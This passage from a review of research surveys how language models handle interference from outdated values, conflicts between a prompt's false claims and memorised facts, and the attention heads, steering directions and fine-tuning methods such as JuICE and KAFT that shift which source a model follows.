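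The two matches on the left have the same total as the two non-matches on the right, so no such score can be high for all matches and low for all non-matches. The layer can signal a match only by changing where it attends. With a second layer and a residual stream, the first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position and the second can compare the two, much like the two steps of an induction head. Networks with this design reached a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that solved their tasks perfectly. Large pretrained models have far more layers than they need for this, so the limit must come from what they learned.

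All 15 models in Gong's main experiment are open and have at most 14 billion weights, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They also had to answer immediately, so the results are weak evidence about current models that reason before they reply.

### Forty-six values that keep changing

N-back tests memory for a letter a fixed number of steps back. More often, users want the latest value of something that has changed several times, such as an address or a deadline. Older information can get in the way of newer information, which psychologists call proactive interference. Wang and Sun tested language models for it in *Unable to Forget*.

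The prompts list categories, or keys, whose values keep changing. "Visual art" might go from "Braque" to "Pollock" to "Basquiat" to "seascape", while "tools" and "landform" change in between. At the end, the model has to give the last value of each key. The full test had 46 keys, each with 3 to 400 values in random order. Ordinary long-context tests hide one fact in a text and make the text longer, which mixes the difficulty of searching with that of telling similar items apart. Here the search is easy, because the answer is always the last entry for its key.

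Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so that each doubling cost about the same number of points:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* · log(updates per key)

Most medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy and were close to zero at 400 updates, while the largest declined more slowly. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more updates they came from further back, and with the most updates many were words that had never appeared in the prompt.

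More updates also make the prompt longer, so length alone might have caused the decline. In a control experiment, Wang and Sun kept the prompt at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys and scored under 5% with all 46. Input length can't explain that drop, but neither can the number of old values competing with each answer, since both stayed the same. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy falls when the model has to report more keys at once.

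In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping prompt length equal and changing only the number of old values. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion weights made errors when a variable's value had changed 64 times, but they answered every matched 320-line prompt correctly when it contained no earlier values for that variable. Of 333 errors by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right variable.

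The order of the updates affected how accuracy declined. When Wang and Sun listed all the updates to one key before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. When the updates were in random order, accuracy declined gradually.

### Model size and window length

Wang and Sun tested 30 models and found that larger ones resisted interference better (p = 0.005), while the length of the context window made no measurable difference (p = 0.886). Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation in resistance between models.

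Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar design with 39 models and found that model size explained just 6% of the variation in recalling the last values, which could easily be chance. They had to estimate the sizes of the many closed models, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. The two studies do agree that a model with a longer context window, even one of a million tokens, is not necessarily better at telling the current value from old ones.

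### Telling the model to forget

People can set aside outdated information when told to. Wang and Sun tested whether language models can do the same by inserting an instruction late in the list to forget all earlier updates to a key. After 100 updates, this changed accuracy by less than 10 points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. The errors now clustered around the instruction, and models often returned a value from just before it. Asking models to say where the answer would be didn't help either. They correctly said it was at the end, but then gave an old value.

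The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, before a new request with the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The fake exchange apparently made the earlier entries look like part of a finished task. The remedy is crude because it makes the model less likely to use any of the earlier text, including parts that may still matter.

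Labelling individual old values can help more than a general instruction to forget. Guo and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a user changes a preference and later mentions an old one, close to the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference in 85% of these cases. When the user said in the later mention that the old preference was no longer current, the rate fell to 26%, and for GPT-4o it fell from 19% to zero. Some of the original errors were probably due to ambiguity, since a user who mentions an old preference without comment might have gone back to it. But even when the old preference was clearly labelled, Qwen made more errors if it was near the question than if it was further away.

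### Whether "capacity" is the right word

Wang and Sun interpret their results as a limit on working memory. Accuracy fell in a similar way whether they added updates, added keys or made each value longer, and they argue that all three use up a single limited resource. But a transformer still has the latest value in its cache when it gives the wrong answer, so this interpretation is less natural for a model than it would be for people.

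Guo and colleagues showed that the current value also remains in the model's later computations. When the model answered with an old value, a probe on its final layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With a probe trained on scrambled labels, the probability was 6% or less.

Competition for attention can produce a steady decline without anything running out. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If each of *k* old values has an attention score Δ below that of the current one, their formula becomes

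P(current value) = 1 / (1 + *k* · e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 4, the chance of a right answer is 95% with 3 old values, 69% with 25, 52% with 50, 35% with 100 and 12% with 400. Through the middle of that range, each doubling of the number of old values lowers the chance by about 17 points, which resembles the straight line that Wang and Sun observed. The chance falls even though the current value's score never changes, because the old values together draw more attention. The formula can't account for the sudden collapse when updates come one key at a time, so this simple kind of competition isn't the whole explanation.

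Chattaraj and Raj also found evidence against a single capacity when they asked models for either the first or the last value in the same sequences. Scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated (R² = 0.044), whereas if a shared store were filling up, models that were good at one should have been good at the other. All 39 models did worse on the last values, while people in comparable experiments usually do worse on the first. These results call for some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. OpenAI's o1 scores 86% on first values after 300 updates in one table and 100% in another.

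"Resistance to interference" describes the measurements better than "capacity". "Capacity" can misleadingly suggest a fixed number of storage places, but adding more places would not help. The word is harmless if it means the number of competing values that a model can handle.

Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values received a share of attention about 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one improved Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 89% and Gemma-2-9B from 47% to 92%, though a simpler, fixed version of the shift only raised Qwen2.5-14B from 41% to 42%. Gong's sharpening achieved almost nothing, but it strengthens whatever preference a head already has. Guo and colleagues instead reversed the preference, using a program that had already identified the current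 value. The two findings are compatible if models often attend to a plausible but wrong item, as they also did on Gong's lures.

### Newer models

Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025 and found that models with a reasoning mode generally did no better than those without. On the basic task, they now do better. In each of 36 scenarios, Guo and colleagues changed one value 256 times and asked for the latest. GPT-4o, allowed one sentence of reasoning, got 4 right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

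The test by Chattaraj and Raj was easier in one respect than the test with 46 keys, because the models had to report only one value. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72% of the last values correctly after 300 updates. Six reasoning models, including o1 and o3, scored 0% from 50 updates onward, although three of them had scored 98% at 10 updates. Such a complete drop is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and may be due more to the older models or the test procedure than to reasoning itself.

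Frontier models still often fail when each update depends on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of a warehouse with 16 slots, in which 2,048 operations move parcels between slots and some operations don't count because they were cancelled or were only tests. The model has to identify which parcel is in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and hit the output limit on another nine. The models had no tools, and a short program could have replayed the log without error.

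Telling similar items apart is only part of the difficulty here. In one failed attempt, Opus 4.8 traced a parcel backwards through 210 moves without a mistake, then misread one line and followed the wrong slot from there. A model with 99.5% accuracy per move would get through 210 moves without an error only about 35% of the time.

### Writing the current values down

When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots instead of the log, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 answered all 40 questions correctly. Listing the contents partway through the log also seems to help. In a pilot with four logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got none right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got two. When the researchers inserted an accurate list before the last 512 operations, both models got all four right, although the older entries were still in the prompt.

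Smaller models can't always use such a note. Guo and colleagues also added the current value to their preference dialogues, just before the question. Accuracy rose from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, which often gave a different answer even though the correct one came right before the question.

A written value also goes out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this with two small models that had to move files without touching locked ones. The models were occasionally told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B gave commands without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did, and it made little difference whether its earlier reasoning stayed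 in the context. But in episodes twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes led to more unsafe moves when the situation changed after the model had written them. In 75 cases, a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then a message announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when Mouseli and Moayedi had deleted its notes. With the notes kept and fresh reasoning allowed, it moved the file in 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also been switched earlier in the history, and the model may have confused the new message with the old one. The researchers then numbered the messages and told the model that each was a separate event. In a rerun with fresh reasoning, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13.

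## "The capital of Poland is London": one false statement against a memorized fact

When a value has changed several times in a prompt, the old and new versions are both in the context. But the rival answer can also be in the weights, where no later message can delete it or label it as outdated. The simplest test of such a conflict consists of one false statement and a question about it:

> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

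Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced this test in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and recorded whether a model gave the capital in the prompt (London) or the one it had memorised (Warsaw). Either answer can be reasonable, because the prompt could be a reading exercise, where the answer is London, or contain a mistake that a helpful reader would correct. The experiment therefore measures which answer a model tends to give, not its accuracy.

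The researchers mainly used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it. The models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared frequently. A famous city in the prompt, such as Beijing, was less likely to displace the memorised capital than an obscure one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models also gave the memorised capital more often, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries. However, the largest Pythia model in the study had only 2.8 billion weights.

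### The same test on 31 models

In September 2026, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller) repeated the experiment with 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion weights. It used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and about 1,900 more about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and official languages.

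On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time, ranging from about 1% for Qwen3-14B to 89% for the largest Ministral-3 Instruct model. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 across all six kinds of fact. Within a family, however, the rate does not rise steadily with size. Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised capital in about 64% of cases, Pythia-6.9B in 34% and Pythia-12B in 44%. Yu and colleagues had tested Pythia models only up to 2.8B, where the rate was highest, so size looked like a better predictor than it is.

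### When there is no memorised fact to override

A small model that repeats "London" may be following the context, or it may never have learned that the capital is Warsaw. Roughly,

share of memorised answers = share of facts the model knows × share of those it keeps despite the prompt

Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also asked for each fact without a false statement. Pythia-160M got only 13% right across the six kinds of fact, so it could hardly have given the memorised answer more often than that, even if it had ignored every false statement. With the false statements, it gave the answer in the prompt 71% of the time, but most of those cases involved no conflict with a memorised fact. When asked who wrote a book, no GPT-2 model and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights gave a single correct answer.

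Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights had memorized 85% or more of them. The correlations with size are also weakest for these two kinds of fact, at 0.48 and 0.43, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other four. Part of the apparent effect of size probably arises because larger models have memorized more facts.

Small models also copy the named city regardless of the sentence's meaning. When the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London", Pythia-160M still preferred the named city to the true capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". In Pythia-12B, the same change lowered the rate from 51% to 9%.

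### Well-known and little-known countries

The developers of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 have not published their training text, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country appears in it from a general list of word frequencies. They then sorted the countries into ten groups, from rarest to most common. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more frequent for more common countries. Their share rose from 11% to 75% in Pythia-12B and from 2% to 66% in Qwen3-Base-4B, a model without post-training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found a related effect in five recent models, including the commercial models GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once each model had stated its own answer, it kept to popular facts more often when contradicted.

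Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may store even rare capitals firmly because they were trained on so much text (36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia). The results for Qwen3-14B can't support this, because it gave the memorised capital in at most 2.4% of cases in any group, too few to show a difference between groups. Qwen3-Base-14B is better evidence, because it gave the memorised capital in 21% to 32% of cases in every group, with no upward trend. But if it stores all the capitals firmly, it is puzzling that it gives them so rarely. How the model interprets the prompt may matter more here than how firmly it stores the fact.

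### One model, from 0% to 95%

The wording of the question had a larger effect than size or frequency. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and tried five ways of asking for the capital. These are three of the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Text after the false statement | Memorised answers |
| --- | --- |
| Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | 0% |
| The capital of Poland is | 71% |
| Of course, the capital of Poland is | 95% |

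The paper's figure of "up to 95" percentage points is the gap in memorised answers between the top and bottom rows for the model most sensitive to wording. The abstract's figure of 80 points seems to come from a separate test on Pythia that counted answers taken from the prompt. Most of the newer models also had large gaps, including 93 points for Qwen3-32B, while the gaps for GPT-2 were 7 to 16 points.

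Qwen3-14B evidently knows the capitals, so ignorance doesn't explain its 0%. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading test, where the answer should come from the passage, while "of course" suggests that the answer should come from common knowledge. If the model has learned these conventions, both of its answers are reasonable.

In GPT-2 small, the question format had the opposite effect. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, gave it prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the true answer 5% of the time, and 50% of the time when they replaced the second sentence with a question. An induction head can easily complete a sentence that repeats the previous one word for word, and a question makes this copying harder. No single wording is therefore neutral,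 and a model's score on one wording is weak evidence of how much it relies on its context in general.

### Longer passages and post-training

Models follow a false claim more often when the text around it supports it. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. This raised the follow rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Qwen3-Base-8B rose from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 medium was already at 94% and rose to 95%. The Ministral-3 Instruct models had the lowest rates with the full passage, at 71% to 76%.

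The extra length alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's follow rate jumped from 29% to 93%, but in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models the rate fell, by up to 39 percentage points. The jump in Pythia-2.8B is hard to explain. Models are often influenced most by whatever came last, but when the paragraph came before the false statement, leaving the statement right next to the question, the rate was only 41%. Stating the falsehood twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

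Averaged across the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the Ministral-3 versions trained for reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct. The direction of the effect also varied with the kind of fact. In Qwen3-8B, post-training raised the share by 5 points for capitals but lowered it by 60 for book authors.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without chat formatting and read only the first ten tokens of each answer. This made the models comparable, but the post-trained models didn't get the format they had learned, and the reasoning models had no room to reason. The results don't show how these models would respond to a user who made the same mistake in a chat.

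### Where the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to score both answers at every layer and see when a model begins to favour one. In every model family, the scores for the two capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Dotsinski and colleagues saw practically no sign of either answer in the first 15. About half of each answer's final score came from the last layer. Earlier layers may still contribute to the answer, because the logit lens misses information that is not yet in the form of an output token.

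Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that favour one answer over the other. They converted each head's output into logits, as if it were the only contribution to the answer, and subtracted the logit for London from the logit for Warsaw. In Pythia-1.4B, head 7 in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorised capital. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, which reversed its effect, answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

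Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers to only 50%. The researchers also found that the head mostly promotes geographical words. On CounterFact, a collection of facts from many subjects, the intervention made both kinds of answer less common, and more answers were neither. So the head seems to help retrieve places rather than act as a general switch between the prompt and memorised facts.

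### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to propose a fuller account of what happens when a prompt says the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information about each word at that word's position. Attention then carries the relation ("capital of") to the last position, followed by the country. Finally, in the middle and late layers, *memory heads* retrieve "Paris" and *context heads* copy "Rome", and the conflict arises where their outputs are combined.

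The evidence for these steps comes from blocking attention between particular words. When the model's answer was "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" *less* likely, so the model was using part of the false statement to retrieve the true answer. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. With both statements present, it copied the answer from the true statement instead of retrieving it from the country's name.

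Jin and colleagues used this account to control which answer the models gave, by setting to zero the outputs of heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models with up to 13 billion weights, removing heads that favoured the prompt raised the share of memorised capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the share of capitals taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. They chose the heads using questions about capitals, and the results on other facts were uneven. On questions about continents, memorised answers rose from 31% to 91% in Llama-2-7B but only from 42% to 53% in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues did not test whether removing the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

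### Some "memory" heads only prevent copying

An attention head can favour the true answer without storing the fact itself. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found two heads in GPT-2 small that strongly supported true answers, yet both attended mainly to the false word in the prompt. They appeared to suppress that word, which would leave the true answer ahead if the rest of the model had already retrieved it.

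Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether such heads suppress only falsehoods or copying in general. They put the true fact in the prompt and strengthened the heads' attention to it tenfold. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, this should not have made true answers less frequent, but GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 70%. Pythia-6.9B's rate also fell below 70% when the researchers strengthened its corresponding heads, and the model often continued with "the" or "also" instead. The heads evidently suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

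In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as when the prompt asks who makes the Honda Aviator. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so much of what had looked like recall was copying from the subject's name.

These heads may also be harder to find in newer models. When Dotsinski and colleagues adjusted the heads that seemed to matter most in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

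### Heads that change sides

Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads assumes that a head keeps its role from one prompt to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many do not. They removed one head at a time from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a coherent false passage. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the first test, two lowered it when removed in the second. For example, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability by 13 points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the passage.

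(The paper calls these four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head whose removal helps the false answer is a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both kinds of information, and that a head's input determines which one dominates. This makes it risky to change several heads together. Given a coherent false passage, the Gemma model assigned the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the single most helpful head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Changing an early head alters the input of later ones, which may then behave differently than they did when the researchers tested them one at a time.

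They also built a small theoretical model in which this happens. It has two layers with one head each. Together, the two heads work as an induction head and copy the word from the prompt, but the second can also attend to the country and retrieve its capital. The model copies from the prompt if

e^*C*₁ · *C*₃ > e^*C*₂ · *C*₄

and otherwise gives the memorised fact. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the second head's attention scores for the word to be copied and for the country, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ are the strengths with which it writes the copied and the memorised answer. If *C*₁ is 3 and *C*₂ is 2, the word to be copied gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the country, so the memorised answer wins only if the head writes it more than 2.7 times as strongly.

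If the model copies the word from the prompt instead of recalling the memorised fact, removing either head reduces copying, so testing one head at a time classifies both as context heads. But without the first head, the second cannot find the word to copy and only retrieves facts. Removing both heads therefore also removes the memorised answer.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues' remedy, called JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this problem by measuring all the heads before changing any of them:

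1. Using a few examples (four in the main experiments), find heads that push towards the wanted answer when scaled up or down, and keep only those that never work against it in any type of conflict.
2. Run the model on the prompt without changes and save the outputs of these heads.
3. Run it again on the same prompt and add a multiple of each saved output to the same head's new output. The multiple is negative for heads that push the wrong way.

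In the two-layer model, the second head's saved output consists mainly of the false answer. Subtracting this output in the second run cancels the false answer, but the head can still retrieve the fact.

The table gives the Gemma model's accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of fact used in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues. An answer counts as correct if it is true.

| Method | No false statement | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
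| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Head removal (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

With JuICE, the models recovered nearly all the facts they could state when the prompt contained no false statement, even after a coherent false passage. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy after a false passage rose from 0.2% to 83.0%. The heads were chosen using only questions about capitals, yet they transferred to questions about authors and companies much better than the geographical head in Pythia would suggest. The recovery also shows that the models still had the true answers available in some form when they repeated the false ones.

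Steering towards the context worked less completely. On five data sets where the model was supposed to follow the context, JuICE raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 43% to 67%. On one of them, NQ-Swap, which pairs real search questions with passages in which researchers have replaced the correct answer, the model gave the passage's answer 35% of the time, up from 19%. JuICE also needs a second run of the model, and someone must decide in advance whether the model should follow the context or its memory, since a model steered towards its memory would reject true corrections as firmly as false ones.

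### A single direction for choosing the source

JuICE changes the heads that produce the answers, whereas Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where a model represents the choice between the context and its memory. Their prompts contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the memorised answer when told to ignore the context and the context's answer when told to use it. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 95% of pairs right.

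They then copied attention outputs at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But when the switch was from memory to context, the new answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the instruction and later ones retrieve the answer. Layer 24 was necessary for both answers, and the researchers suggest that it loads one or the other depending on the instruction. A head in such a layer would look like a memory head in some prompts and a context head in others, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

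Minder and colleagues next trained a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16, a vector *u* of length 1, so that exchanging the component along *u* between two runs would switch the answer. To steer the model, they replaced this component with a fixed number *c* and left the rest of the vector *h* unchanged:

*h′* = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

They used *c* = 6 for the context and *c* = −6 for memory. If a prompt about Poland produced a component of 1.5, for example, they would set it to 6 to get "London" or to −6 to get "Warsaw".

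With this one number set and no written instruction in the prompt, the model got 83% of pairs right. The same direction also worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never been trained on the task. That model got 73% of pairs right, much more than with written instructions. In the version without post-training, the direction worked well when the prompt included examples of the task and failed completely without them. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

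Since the direction works in models without the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning probably didn't create it. Models that followed the instructions better also had a larger difference along this direction between the two instructions (a correlation of 0.91). It is less clear that the direction determines the answer when a prompt contains no instruction, as in the original test about Poland. Setting the value by hand shows that it can determine the answer, but showing that it normally does would require comparing its natural values in prompts where the model says "London" and prompts where it says "Warsaw".

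Other work on Llama models points to similar layers. *REAL* (2025) found layers 5 and 11 to 16 of Llama-3-8B useful for steering between context and memory. In *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025) gave the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B a true statement, a false one and an announcement that the "correct" or "incorrect" answer would follow. Activation patching at the word "correct" had a strong effect in layers 2 to 9, while patching at the last position had an effect from about layer 6 onward. This fits the idea that the model processes the instruction first and then passes it on, though the study used only two facts.

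*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steers the model by adding a multiple of a vector at one layer, which shifts each prompt's activations from where they started instead of setting them all to a fixed value. It scores answers by whether they contain only the memorised fact, only the context's claim, both or neither. These categories matter because steering a model away from one answer doesn't guarantee that it will give the other, as the extra wrong answers on CounterFact showed.

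Steering towards the context also works best when the model can copy the answer directly. Minder and colleagues included arithmetic problems in which the context redefines the value of an expression. Given (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model only has to repeat the 7. Given 5 + 1 = 8, it has to use 8 in place of 6 to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is 4. Models were worse at the second kind of problem, both with steering and after fine-tuning.

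## Training a model to follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones

With JuICE, someone has to choose in advance between the context and pretrained knowledge. Another approach is to train the model to choose for itself. In 2022, Li and colleagues at Google (not the group behind JuICE) tried this in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, the paper that compared a model's activations to human working memory. They wanted the model to rank its sources in this order:

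relevant context > pretrained knowledge > irrelevant context

The aim was to correct a model without retraining it. A company could keep a list of corrections in plain English and add the relevant one to the context when a question needs it. This would work only if the model follows the correction over what it has memorised, and ignores an irrelevant passage when the search system supplies one by mistake.

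The paper defines a passage as relevant if it entails an answer to the question, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. A passage can therefore be irrelevant even if it is on the right topic and contains the right word. *Controllability* is how often the model gives the answer in a relevant passage that contradicts its pretrained knowledge, so it is a follow rate. *Robustness* is how often the model avoids taking an answer from an irrelevant passage.

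One question in the paper asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, with a passage altered to say that Waters reunites with his bandmates from the Rolling Stones. The model should follow the passage and answer "The Rolling Stones", although the group was Pink Floyd. Another question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage says how Norman art survived in Britain, as stonework and metalwork, so the model should ignore it. T5, an earlier Google model, did the opposite in both cases, answering "Pink Floyd" to the first question and "stonework and metalwork" to the second.

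### Four kinds of training example

Li and colleagues called their method knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. It has four steps:

1. Ask the pretrained model each question without a passage and record its closed-book answer, including "I don't know".
2. Collect relevant and irrelevant passages from public question sets. Some irrelevant passages are random, and others are harder to reject because they are on the same topic.
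3. Make counterfactual passages. A T5 model invents a wrong but plausible answer, and a program puts it in place of the true one throughout the passage. For example, the ministers who dissolved the Warsaw Pact now meet in Russia instead of Hungary.
4. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of all these passages, with the targets below.

| Passage | Target answer | Note the model must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
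| Relevant | The true answer | "from context" |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage | "from context" |
| Irrelevant | The model's own closed-book answer | "irrelevant context" |
| None | The model's own closed-book answer | "empty context" |

When a passage is irrelevant, the training target is the answer the model would have given without it, even though that answer can be wrong. This teaches the model only that the passage should make no difference. Most question sets use the correct answer as the target even when the passage doesn't contain it. A model can then reduce its errors only by producing the answer from its weights, so it learns that it doesn't need the passage. One drawback of using a model's own answers is that every model needs its own training set.

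### Results for T5 and PaLM

The researchers tested T5 models with 3 and 11 billion weights and all three sizes of PaLM. They measured controllability on questions that all five models could answer without a passage, so every counterfactual passage conflicted with the models' pretrained knowledge.

After KAFT, the largest PaLM model was 24 times as controllable as after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of questions. The ratio is so large because the ordinary version rarely followed the passage. Scores can't exceed 100%, so it scored at most about 4%. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 15%. Li and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that larger models ignore the context more, but in the published version they wrote only that larger models may do so. Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse, and KAFT was the only kind of fine-tuning that consistently made models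 more controllable than before.

The largest PaLM model's robustness was 6 times as high with KAFT as with ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as high as before any fine-tuning. Larger size didn't improve robustness either. Before fine-tuning, the larger T5 model was slightly less robust than the smaller one, and PaLM-62B was slightly less robust than PaLM-8B.

Most of the gain in controllability came from the counterfactual passages, but cleaner data also helped. None of the training sets in this table contained a counterfactual passage:

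| Training data | TriviaQA passages treated as relevant that don't support the answer | Follow rate, PaLM-62B | Follow rate, T5-11B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question sets | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, counting any passage that contains the answer as relevant | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with a stricter filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, without TriviaQA | None | 52% | 69% |

Cleaning the data more than tripled PaLM's follow rate. The gain from the last step, leaving out TriviaQA, may not be due to cleaning alone, since that step also changes which questions the model trains on.

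There was little sign that training on false answers made the models memorize them. Without a passage, the largest PaLM model's answers matched the false ones 0.6% of the time before KAFT and 0.7% afterwards. The biggest rise was in the smaller T5 model, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

The robustness score is less convincing because it counts an answer as a success if at least half of its words don't come from the passage, even if the answer is invented. The notes about relevance are a more direct test. On 1,000 questions, half of them with relevant passages, the larger T5 model had 98% recall and 84% precision. If these figures refer to spotting relevant passages, the model wrongly accepted about one irrelevant passage in five.

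T5 and PaLM are now old models, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The idea of mixing helpful, false and useless passages in training has lasted.

### The forerunner: swapped names

The counterfactual passages build on work by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a T5 model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still says Germany. They measured this with a memorisation ratio:

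memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + swapped-in answers)

The ratio is 100% minus the follow rate, excluding answers that matched neither the passage nor what the model had learned in training. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It also rose when a worse search system supplied the training passages. Li and colleagues later found the same effect with noisy data.

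As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, increasing its size by a quarter. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on news questions, a type the model had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on the unaltered news questions but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the unaltered training questions, presumably because memorised answers had been useful there.

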